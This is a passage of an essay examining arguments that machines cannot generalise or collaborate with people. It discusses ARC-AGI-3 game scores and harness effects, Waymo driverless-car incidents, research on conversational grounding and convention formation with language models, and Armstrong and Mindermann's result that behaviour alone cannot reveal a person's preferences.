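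The best reply accepts nearly all of this and denies only that a machine has to consist of facts and rules. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical connections until its outputs fit its training examples, and nobody will find a rule about gears among those connections. The network runs on arithmetic, but this arithmetic is no more a set of rules about driving than the chemistry of nerve cells is.

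Dreyfus addressed this reply in the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He agreed that networks avoid his objection to stored rules, but he raised another. Any set of examples can be extended to new cases in endless ways, and he doubted that a network would extend them as we do unless it shared our needs and something like our bodies. This is a good objection, partly because we can test it by giving a trained system something new and checking whether it responds sensibly. Language models have at least weakened it, since they have no bodies but seem to pick up from human writing much of our sense of which things are alike.

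### Landgrebe and Smith on systems without a model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith aim at something much stronger in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Dreyfus's argument leaves room for a machine of a different kind. Theirs is meant to cover every computer, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can do only what we can express as mathematics that it can run.
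2. To match human intelligence, it would need an adequate mathematical model of the mind, or of the behaviour that minds produce in society.
3. Minds and societies are complex systems, which keep changing their own parts and the ways those parts interact.
4. No mathematical model of such a system is adequate, including one that a computer learns from data.
5. So no computer will match human intelligence.

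The fourth premise is less obvious for learned models, because people don't have to write equations for them. Landgrebe and Smith answer that learning from data works when the past is a fair sample of the future, as it is with rolls of a die. A household's past evenings are a poor guide to its evenings after a baby arrives, and societies go through comparable changes all the time.

They are right that training data can go out of date and that nobody can predict a household exactly. The second premise seems to be the weak point, because acting competently within a system takes much less than an adequate model of it. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months away, but they can make useful forecasts for tomorrow and correct them as new measurements come in. Norman's wife also copes with him without having a mathematical model of him.

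Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that she copes by means other than computation, so her success is no evidence about computers. But then they need an independent reason to think that approximation plus correction will always fall short for a computer. The complexity of people isn't one, because it is just as much an obstacle for other people. Their argument at least has the right form to establish a limit in principle, but it doesn't succeed.

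### Chess on a smaller board

To test whether machines could cope with novelty, Norman imagined chess on a 7-by-7 board with much the same rules. He said people could learn the new game in a few minutes, though they might take years to play it well, while programmers would have to rebuild a chess program from scratch. He concluded that "there is no generality" and therefore advised giving up on real collaboration for "as long as that's going to be the case".

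This was true of the strongest chess programs in 2006, but not of every program. In the early 1990s, Barney Pell wrote one that took the rules of a newly invented chess-like game and played it. In 2005, Stanford researchers launched a competition for programs that must play an unfamiliar game from its rules, without human help. Such programs were much weaker than specialised chess engines, but they didn't need to be rebuilt for each new game.

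DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was both general and strong. It started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In 2020, a DeepMind team that included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik trained it on nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling and one in which players may capture their own pieces. Someone had to program the rules of each version, but not any new strategy. AlphaZero then needed an enormous number of practice games, whereas Norman's players needed a few minutes.

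Language models can take in new rules by reading them, but for a while they applied them badly. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings were legal, first under normal rules and then with the knights and bishops starting in each other's places. GPT-4 did well on ordinary chess but not much better than chance on the altered version, even though it could say where the pieces now stood. The change makes little difference to a person who knows how a knight moves. At that point, Dreyfus's doubt about generalisation still looked about right.

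(Norman's proposal is also incomplete in a way he didn't mention. Each side has eight pieces in its back row, and a 7-by-7 board has room for seven. Before two people can play, they have to agree which piece to leave out.)

### Games without instructions

A newer test is harder than Norman's because the player has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a collection of small, unfamiliar video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move, but isn't told what the controls do, how the objects behave or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

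The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level, it is the human number of actions divided by the machine's number, squared:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

A machine that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean either that a system completed no levels or that it completed some by inefficient trial and error.

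The human comparison slightly overstates how well people do. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if two of them finished it. A typical person would not finish them all. The human action count for each level also comes only from people who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two figures for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

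The two September figures come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes each screen to the model and returns its move. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness and is the figure to compare with the 0.50% from March. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness and measures what the model can do when its earlier reasoning is preserved.

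A model's score can drop a lot when it loses its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded an earlier OpenAI model's reasoning after every action, and that the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history about tripled its earlier score. Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

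The 99.9% is still a meaningful result, though. A harness can amount to cheating if it contains strategy. In one experiment in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Like Norman's designer, the researchers had done the thinking beforehand. Memory is different because it gives the model no information about the game. People taking the test remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher figure seems at least as fair for a comparison with people. Memory also can't explain the whole rise, since without the extra features the older model scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

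With those features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 97% to 100% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, probably with the more favourable harness. This generality is recent and far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November, solves 96.5% of the original ARC puzzles, which test-takers solve from a few worked examples, but scores only 2.55% on the games.

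Someone may still have prepared Astra for this kind of game. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. A developer could generate huge numbers of lookalike games and train a model on them. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes this harder, but outsiders can't rule it out. If it did happen, the developers foresaw the type of problem and the model worked out the particular cases, which is still more than the engineers in Norman's stories could get from their rules.

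Norman's conclusion therefore no longer follows under the condition he set. The lack of generality was a limit of the method, and a different method has at least partly overcome it. The result doesn't affect his separate argument that partners need a shared history. Landgrebe and Smith can also accept the result, because ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and they think mathematics can model such systems. Traffic, unlike the games, involves people and keeps moving while the model computes its next action.

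### Driverless cars

In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk to researchers on automated vehicles, Norman said that cars could already handle a very high percentage of situations, and that the last few per cent contained the hardest ones.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has gone furthest in the United States with nobody at the wheel. Its software learns from recorded driving and from simulations, where engineers can stage rare events as often as they like, and it predicts several things that each nearby person or vehicle might do next. The car can often handle something strange without understanding it. For example, it can treat a mattress on the road as a solid obstacle, slow down and go round it without knowing how it got there. If the car can't choose a plan, it can stop, or send a remote worker a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and then carry on driving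 itself.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes but doesn't publish the matching number of miles, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The best-known comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles with no human driver and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles, through September 2025. The company has an interest in the result and chooses where its cars drive, but the difference is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. It is too early to compare deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

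Gestures are a harder case, since a raised hand can mean "stop", "thank you" or "go ahead". In 2019, Waymo released a video of one of its cars obeying a police officer who was directing traffic at a junction with broken lights. The video shows that a car can follow gestures, but not how reliably. In December 2025, a Waymo car with passengers drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles, close to a suspect lying on the ground. Most people would have known from the scene as a whole to keep away, even without a signal from an officer.

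Some of the failures occur in familiar situations. During the 2025 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, which every learner driver knows not to do. Some of these happened after the company had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December to correct the software, but the district reported further cases in January 2026. A learned system may cope with a mattress that nobody foresaw and still get a school bus wrong, and its designers can have trouble finding out why. With hand-written logic, a programmer could at least find the line about school buses and check it.

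In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation. If Waymo's estimate is right, the car handled the unexpected better than a person would have, though a careful person might have driven more slowly outside a school.

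The power cut that darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025 is the best evidence of how these cars handle novelty. They were designed to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. This had worked when surprises came one at a time, but with so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and cars blocked traffic while they waited for answers.

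Driverless cars are evidence against the idea that machines can respond only to situations somebody listed, and unlike the games, they operate among people. They are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because a car has to predict people's behavior only a few seconds ahead and can usually stop when it can't interpret a situation. The crash figures also reflect any help from remote workers, and nobody has published an estimate of what they would be without that help.

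## How shared understanding is built and repaired in conversation

When a Waymo car sends a remote worker a question about whether a lane is closed, its engineers have already decided what the question means and what the car will do with each answer. People who work together usually have to settle what they mean as they talk. If one furniture mover says "take the heavy end", the other has to work out which end that is, and the first has to check whether he has understood. Norman thought machines would never be able to do their part in reaching this kind of understanding, because they have no past in common with us.

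### How people ground what they say

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described conversation as work that speaker and listener do together. The speaker *presents* a remark, and the listener gives some evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh-huh", or a reply that fits. If the evidence is missing or shows a misunderstanding, one of them starts a *repair*. The listener asks "which end?", or the speaker sees him walking to the wrong end and says "no, the other". The remark joins their common ground only once both believe that the listener has understood it.

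Some responses to a message are better evidence of understanding than others. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, apply Clark's four-step ladder to two authors who arrange a phone call by email. The recipient has to notice the message, read it, understand it and act on it. When he replies that he is free tomorrow afternoon, the sender learns that he has done all four, because he could hardly have given that answer otherwise. An automatic read receipt would have shown only that he had opened the message.

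People check their understanding until it is good enough for what they are doing, not until they are certain. Clark and Brennan called this threshold the *grounding criterion*. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li, Brennan and colleagues, 2026; an LVLM is a language model that also takes in images) illustrates the range with two examples. Air traffic control may need perfect accuracy, while two people chatting in a checkout queue need little more than politeness.

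Partners also try to keep their *joint* effort low. It usually takes less work for a speaker to offer a rough description and let the listener ask questions than to compose one that nobody could mistake. Similarly, someone dictating a phone number pauses after every few digits so the listener can respond. The effort also depends on the medium. In speech, an "uh-huh" takes almost no effort, whereas in a typed chat it takes a whole message, though the reader can look back at what the other person wrote.

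Klein and colleagues open with a senior anaesthetist and a resident during an operation on a brain aneurysm. The senior anaesthetist had gone to check on another case when the patient's heart rate fell. The resident corrected it and paged him, but the correction left the heart beating too fast. The senior anaesthetist came in, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic" (fast). The resident answered, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic" (slow).

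The "yeah" accepts the remark, and the rest of the reply repairs it. The senior anaesthetist had seen a fast heartbeat, and now he knew that it followed a slow one, which would have been worse in this operation. They could then work out together what had slowed it. A visitor could have heard every word without understanding the exchange, because it relies on medical training, the state of this operation, and the page that had brought the senior anaesthetist back.

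### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues, including David Woods, asked what automation would need to take part in such work. They begin with what they call the *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to support the joint activity. Each partner gives up some short-term goals, watches for and repairs misunderstandings, stays reasonably predictable, and warns the others before dropping out.

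Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so Alice agrees to lead him. She now has to drive more slowly and ignore a short cut that would be hard to follow. If a third person had made the arrangement and Bob wasn't sure Alice had agreed to it, he might take her side streets as a sign she was lost and give up, while she circled back to look for him. By this standard, the autopilot in Norman's 1989 paper was a bad partner, since it gave the crew no warning that it was near its limit.

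In a second paper from 2004, the group listed ten challenges in making automation a team player. About half concern understanding. A machine would have to enter into the Basic Compact, model what its partners intend and notice when they are in trouble, make its own state and plans obvious, interpret their signals (even a pause can be one), and direct their attention without overloading them. The group thought that no automation then existing or foreseeable could enter fully into the compact as people do, but they could imagine machines joining in a limited way, as a young child or a novice does.

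They are careful about whether people and machines differ fundamentally here, attributing to Woods and the aviation researcher Charles Billings the view that an inherent asymmetry in the ability to coordinate will always make such teams difficult to design. They then describe efforts to reduce that asymmetry. Woods's exasperated question about a "fundamental asymmetry hypothesis" sounds less like an accusation given that he had argued for something similar himself. But Woods treated the lasting difficulty as a reason to design carefully, whereas Norman advised engineers to stop trying.

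### Does common ground need a shared past?

Norman's argument in *The Design of Future Things* has roughly this form:

1. People and machines can work as a team only if they have common ground.
2. Common ground requires a shared history, including an upbringing and dealings with other people.
3. No machine can have that history.
4. So people and machines cannot work as a team.

The third premise is true, at least of upbringing, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what partners bring with them, what has happened since they started, and the present state of the work, which they can often see for themselves. A shared upbringing could contribute only to the first of these. The senior anaesthetist learned about the slow heartbeat from one short sentence, and would have done so even if the two had first met that morning. Drivers on a motorway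 bring little more than the rules of the road and some common habits, yet they coordinate at high speed with people they will never meet.

Klein and colleagues also insist that common ground is the process of grounding rather than a state of having the same knowledge. This is only a limited objection to Norman, because the process needs something to start from, and partners need enough in common to notice that something needs repair. If the resident hadn't known the word "tachycardic", he would have had nothing to correct. Norman's second premise is therefore too strong as written, but a weaker version is still defensible, in which partners who start with less in common have more to build, and those with too little may be unable to build anything.

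The sociologist Harry Collins has given the best reasons for thinking that machines start with too little. He argues, most fully in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), that a language belongs to a community and changes with it, and that people learn to use it properly through *socialisation*, the long process of growing up and working among its speakers. A copy-editor, for instance, has to know to leave a spelling mistake alone in a sentence about spelling mistakes, and no rulebook covers every case like this.

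Language models now handle the copy-editing case easily, which suggests that training on human text gives them part of what people get from socialisation. Collins's own research also suggests that a person can acquire much of a community's understanding just from its talk. He spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

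But Collins had grown up among people before he met any physicists, and the physicists could correct his mistakes. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), he accepts that language models have improved startlingly but denies that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation. He says the models lack anything like the early upbringing that gives people their moral sense, so companies have to correct them afterwards. He allows that future systems might acquire an equivalent if they become good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects. That makes the lack of socialisation a method limit, and a less daunting one than Norman's.

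By 2024, Norman had dropped part of his claim, after a language model helped him shorten his speech. He told it that it had cut the wrong parts, which was a repair in Clark and Brennan's sense, and the repair worked even though he and the model had no shared childhood. He still denied that such systems understand anything. He might say that a machine can take part in repairs without having common ground, but then the lack of common ground should make a difference somewhere else.

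### How often assistants check

The gap between human and machine competence might show in how assistants handle unclear requests. Early language models mostly guessed. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that models tended to presume common ground where people would have checked. They traced part of this to training on human preferences, in which people choose between replies. Someone comparing a full answer with a clarifying question will probably prefer the answer, even if the question would have led to a better one.

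In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared real users' conversations with OpenAI's models, taken from the WildChat and Bing Chat collections, to those in MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

| Share of turns | AI as assistant | Person as assistant |
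|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords a request | 5% | 4% |

Shaikh and colleagues' best-known finding, that the models clarified a third as often as humans, compares the models with their own users, who clarified in 6% of turns. People who played the assistant clarified in only 2%, the same rate as the models, so rare clarification is not peculiar to machines. The larger differences are that the AI assistants covered their uncertainty with long answers and that their users then had far more to correct. Even this comparison is rough, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, because the collections contain different tasks. Helping to book a hotel room requires less clarification than helping to write a short story.

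Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the user's previous turn had also dealt with one. Perhaps one failure causes the next, or some requests are hard throughout.

Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell by 39%. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so splitting the instructions had not made the tasks harder. The models tended to offer a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions after the user had supplied the real details. A person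 might have objected sooner than the simulated user did, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, the result is fairly clear evidence that the models failed to repair their misunderstandings.

Models often fail to check what a user means, at least partly because of how developers have trained them, and different training can reduce the problem. Companies have usually rewarded a model for how good its next reply looks. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated how the conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewarded the replies that led to a good result. This method can reward a clarifying question even though the question accomplishes nothing by itself. In a test, 201 people each wrote a document with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the model without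 this training.

### A puzzle that needs two people

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a task that shows whether two partners end up with the same understanding of what they are doing, which counting questions can't show. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four tiles, and the other, the Worker, has to reproduce it from a set of 24. Forty people each solved four puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by typing messages, half as Helper and half as Worker. The same tiles kept returning, so the partners could settle on names for them. In half the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress.

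Pairs with snapshots got more puzzles right than pairs without them, as human pairs had in earlier studies, but neither group became more accurate with practice. Human pairs in earlier studies also talked more to compensate when they couldn't see each other's work. These pairs didn't, and their clarifications and repairs were less common without the snapshots.

The transcripts suggest why. One Worker placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the progress and went on to the next instruction instead of asking what the board looked like. Another person had GPT-4.1 turn a tile by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the tile came up in the next puzzle. Meanwhile, the people adapted to the machine. The software numbered the tiles, and some Helpers started using the numbers after GPT-4.1 mentioned them ("put ID0 on 0,0"), although they then had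 to remember which tile was which or ask for a list.

Poelitz and colleagues tested only ten people in each combination of role and view, and they ran no human pairs of their own for comparison. They also stress that their results concern GPT-4.1, which was already old when they published.

### Names for odd shapes

Newer models have played a matching game that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave to pairs of people in 1986. The partners had to match pictures of tangrams, figures made from a few geometric shapes that have no agreed names. In the first round, someone might describe a figure as a person on ice with one leg stuck out behind. A few rounds later, "the skater" is enough. Psychologists call a name that a pair settles on in this way a *conceptual pact*. It is a small piece of common ground that the partners clearly formed during the game.

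Two studies from 2026 found that human-AI pairs did badly, although Poelitz and colleagues cite both as showing that people and AI can converge on names too.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had 109 people play 50 rounds each with another person or with GPT-5. The partners took turns describing, and after each round they learned whether the choice was right. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

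| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People mostly said what a figure looked like, while GPT-5 more often described its geometry. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its partners took it for a human 59% of the time, no different from guessing, and the messages became as short as those between people. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. Since many of these participants thought they were playing with a person, prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

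Jones and colleagues suspect that partners have to see the figures similarly before they can agree on names. Two people see them similarly, and presumably so do two copies of GPT-5, which had the same training. A person and GPT-5 have less in common to build on. This supports the weaker version of Norman's premise, because background does seem to matter. But the two machines reached an understanding with each other without an upbringing, which counts against his conclusion.

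Zeng and colleagues found worse results with a harder game. Their 89 pairs had to put 12 pictures of baskets in the right order four times, and could chat freely. Only the human pairs became more accurate, improving from 80% to over 90%. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model sometimes started describing them in the wrong order. Some people asked it clarifying questions and then seemed to give up.

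The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". That seems too strong, because they had turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick. In a follow-up with reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 scored between 92% and 100% in the last round. The follow-up included only one or two pairs at each setting, and none with a person, so it doesn't show that reasoning solves the problem. But describing baskets in the wrong order looks more like losing one's place than failing to understand a partner.

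Shared wording can also mislead, since two copies of one model may use the same words simply because either would have chosen them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by creating false pairs, matching a round from one real pair with a round from another pair about the same shape, at a similar stage of the game. The shared wording largely disappeared in false pairs of people, because only one pair had agreed on a name like "the dinosaur". False pairs of GPT-5 copies shared as much wording as the real ones.

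The real GPT-5 pairs still succeeded in 95% of rounds by describing each shape, in round after round, so fully that a newcomer could have picked it out. Their descriptions were accurate but hardly least joint effort. A person who has to type or read 56 words for every tangram soon wants a shorter name, but a model has no comparable incentive unless its developers supply one. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did so by training a model to communicate successfully and keep its messages short. According to Jones and colleagues, this model formed conventions with human listeners, which it had not done without the training. However, the model always did the describing, so it never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed.

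### Two machines and a maze

Machines also have this trouble with each other, so the difference between people and machines can't fully explain it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. In the paired test, each copy received a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse together than alone. When a single model received both partial maps and had to combine them, about two-thirds of the models could do so without a clear loss, which suggests that most of the difficulty came from having to talk.

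In one game, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions with the row first, and its partner read them with the column first. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same either way round, so the mistake wasn't apparent at first. Two people could easily make the same mistake. A good opening message prevents it, and OpenAI's o3 tended to begin by setting out its coordinate system, the starting position and what it needed to know. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained little beyond what the symbols meant.

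That first message mattered a good deal. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Two copies of a weaker model did much better when o3 wrote only their opening message than they did by themselves, although o3 had seen only half the maze. o3 helped less when it joined late, probably because it tended to copy the careless style of whichever model had started.

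A model can be good at solving mazes and bad at discussing them, and the ability to establish shared understanding seems to need separate training. Human pairs would surely have lost something by splitting the map too, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test any, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have lost less than the models did.

### Who does the repairing

With present systems, people do much of the repair. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on products built on language models. When an answer went wrong, they typically had to work out what the model had misunderstood, supply the missing assumption and steer it back. The practitioners coped by giving the model narrower tasks, building in ways to undo its work, and asking it to restate what it had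 understood.

A restatement is evidence of acceptance, but it ranks low on Clark's ladder. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 often repeated its partner's whole description when reporting that it had placed a basket, yet it sometimes placed the wrong basket, even after a repair. Watching what the model does next is a better check, when there is time and a mistake would do little harm.

People can also fail to repair misunderstandings. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie (2016) had people talk to the chatbot Cleverbot. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard them from a person sitting opposite who repeated them aloud. The researchers told some participants beforehand that a machine chose the words and let others assume they were having an ordinary conversation. People were less likely to start a repair when they read the replies on a screen, and also less likely when they knew that the words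 came from a machine.

This comes close to testing for a relational limit. It also suggests how such a limit could sustain itself, because a machine that people don't bother to correct has fewer chances to get things right. But Cleverbot was a poor conversationalist, and participants who knew what it was may have sensibly judged that correcting it would be pointless. The users of ChatGPT and Bing Chat also knew they were talking to a machine, and they corrected it in 18% of their turns, perhaps because it could act on the correction.

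## Working out what a person wants

A user who corrects a chatbot signals that something is wrong, but people leave much of what they want unsaid, and whoever works with them has to infer it from what they do. If a colleague takes the stairs every day for a month, we stop holding the lift for her. Norman complained in 2006 that he couldn't explain to his navigation system how much scenery he wanted, or when. Perhaps a car could infer this from a record of the roads he takes.

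Working out what a person wants is more ambitious than guessing whether a driver is about to leave the motorway. Goals persist and apply in places the driver has never been, so a car that had learned Norman's goals could choose a route for him in an unfamiliar country. But very different goals can produce the same behaviour, and there is a proof that no amount of watching somebody is enough to tell those goals apart.

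### From choices to goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a *reward function*, which scores each outcome, and the program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in 1998, infers the reward function from behaviour. The program observes a person's choices and, using an assumed model of how people choose, searches for the reward function that would make those choices likely. That function is its estimate of how much the person wants each outcome.

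The model of choosing has to allow for mistakes. Otherwise, when a driver misses a turn, the program must conclude that he wanted to miss it. A common solution is the noisy-choice model:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Q is the action's value, meaning the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β is how reliably the person picks the better action. Someone with a β of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very high β almost always chooses the best action available. With only two options, the formula becomes:

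P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [Q(A) − Q(B)]))

Suppose that a driver takes the scenic road on 88 of 100 similar trips and the motorway on the rest. At least three descriptions of him fit:

| β | Value of scenic road minus value of motorway | Chance he takes the scenic road | What this driver is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Strongly prefers the scenic road but chooses rather carelessly |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | Mildly prefers the scenic road and chooses more carefully |
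| −1 | −2 | 88% | Prefers the motorway but usually picks the road he likes less |

The formula uses only the product of β and the difference in value, and that product is 2 in every row. Recording another thousand trips would make the 88% estimate more precise, but all three descriptions would still fit equally well.

Confusing a strong preference with a mild one is often harmless, because the driver wants the scenic road either way. The difference matters mainly when the car has to weigh his wishes against a passenger's. But if he really prefers the motorway, a helpful car should take it, despite the evidence of 88 trips.

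Engineers normally rule out a negative β, which sounds absurd for a choice of road, even though people reliably choose what they don't want in some situations. A man who wants to give up smoking may light a cigarette after dinner every evening, and a program that models all mistakes as random will infer that he wants that cigarette very much. Forgetfulness like Jim's could cause a similar error. If many drivers leave cruise control on as they take an exit, the program may infer that drivers like to accelerate on exit ramps.

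### A proof that behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the most favourable case. They supposed that a program already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They called this complete pattern of behaviour the person's *policy*, and whatever turns wants into behaviour the *planner*. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, along with all their forgetfulness and bias:

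planner(reward) = policy

The program is given the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward. This is a bit like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. In their one-line proof, which they call trivial, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Jim's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to get home, to crash, or to collect stamps.

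By itself, this shows very little. Scientists can always invent contrived explanations that fit their data, and they reject most of them because simpler ones are available. The surprising result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three silly explanations come very close to this minimum:

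- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- At every moment, the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation, for example that Jim wants to get home safely but forgets things, is probably longer because it has to specify both what he wants and how he falls short of it.

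Suppose the program does find the sensible explanation. We can reverse the reward, so that Jim wants everything he previously wanted to avoid, and reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it gets. The two changes cancel, and Jim's behaviour stays the same. The new explanation needs only a few extra instructions, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it. The program can't determine whether Jim is a fairly competent driver who wants to get home or a very incompetent one who wants to crash.

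A machine that helps somebody without information about their goals can do a lot of harm. Suppose a house must leave a window open or shut, and its owner scores the right choice as +1 and the wrong one as −1. If the house has no information about which she wants, it can choose at random and expect a score of 0, which is 1 point short of the best. If it always opens the window, it risks falling 2 points short, the worst possible shortfall. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply. Whatever a machine does, some reward function leaves it with at least half the worst possible shortfall.

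Two parts of the argument are less secure than the rest. First, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. The results on simplicity therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition. Second, the claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the intricacy of human irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's wants and biases would have to include many details like that. The conjecture seems plausible, but even if it is false, the reversed explanation still causes trouble.

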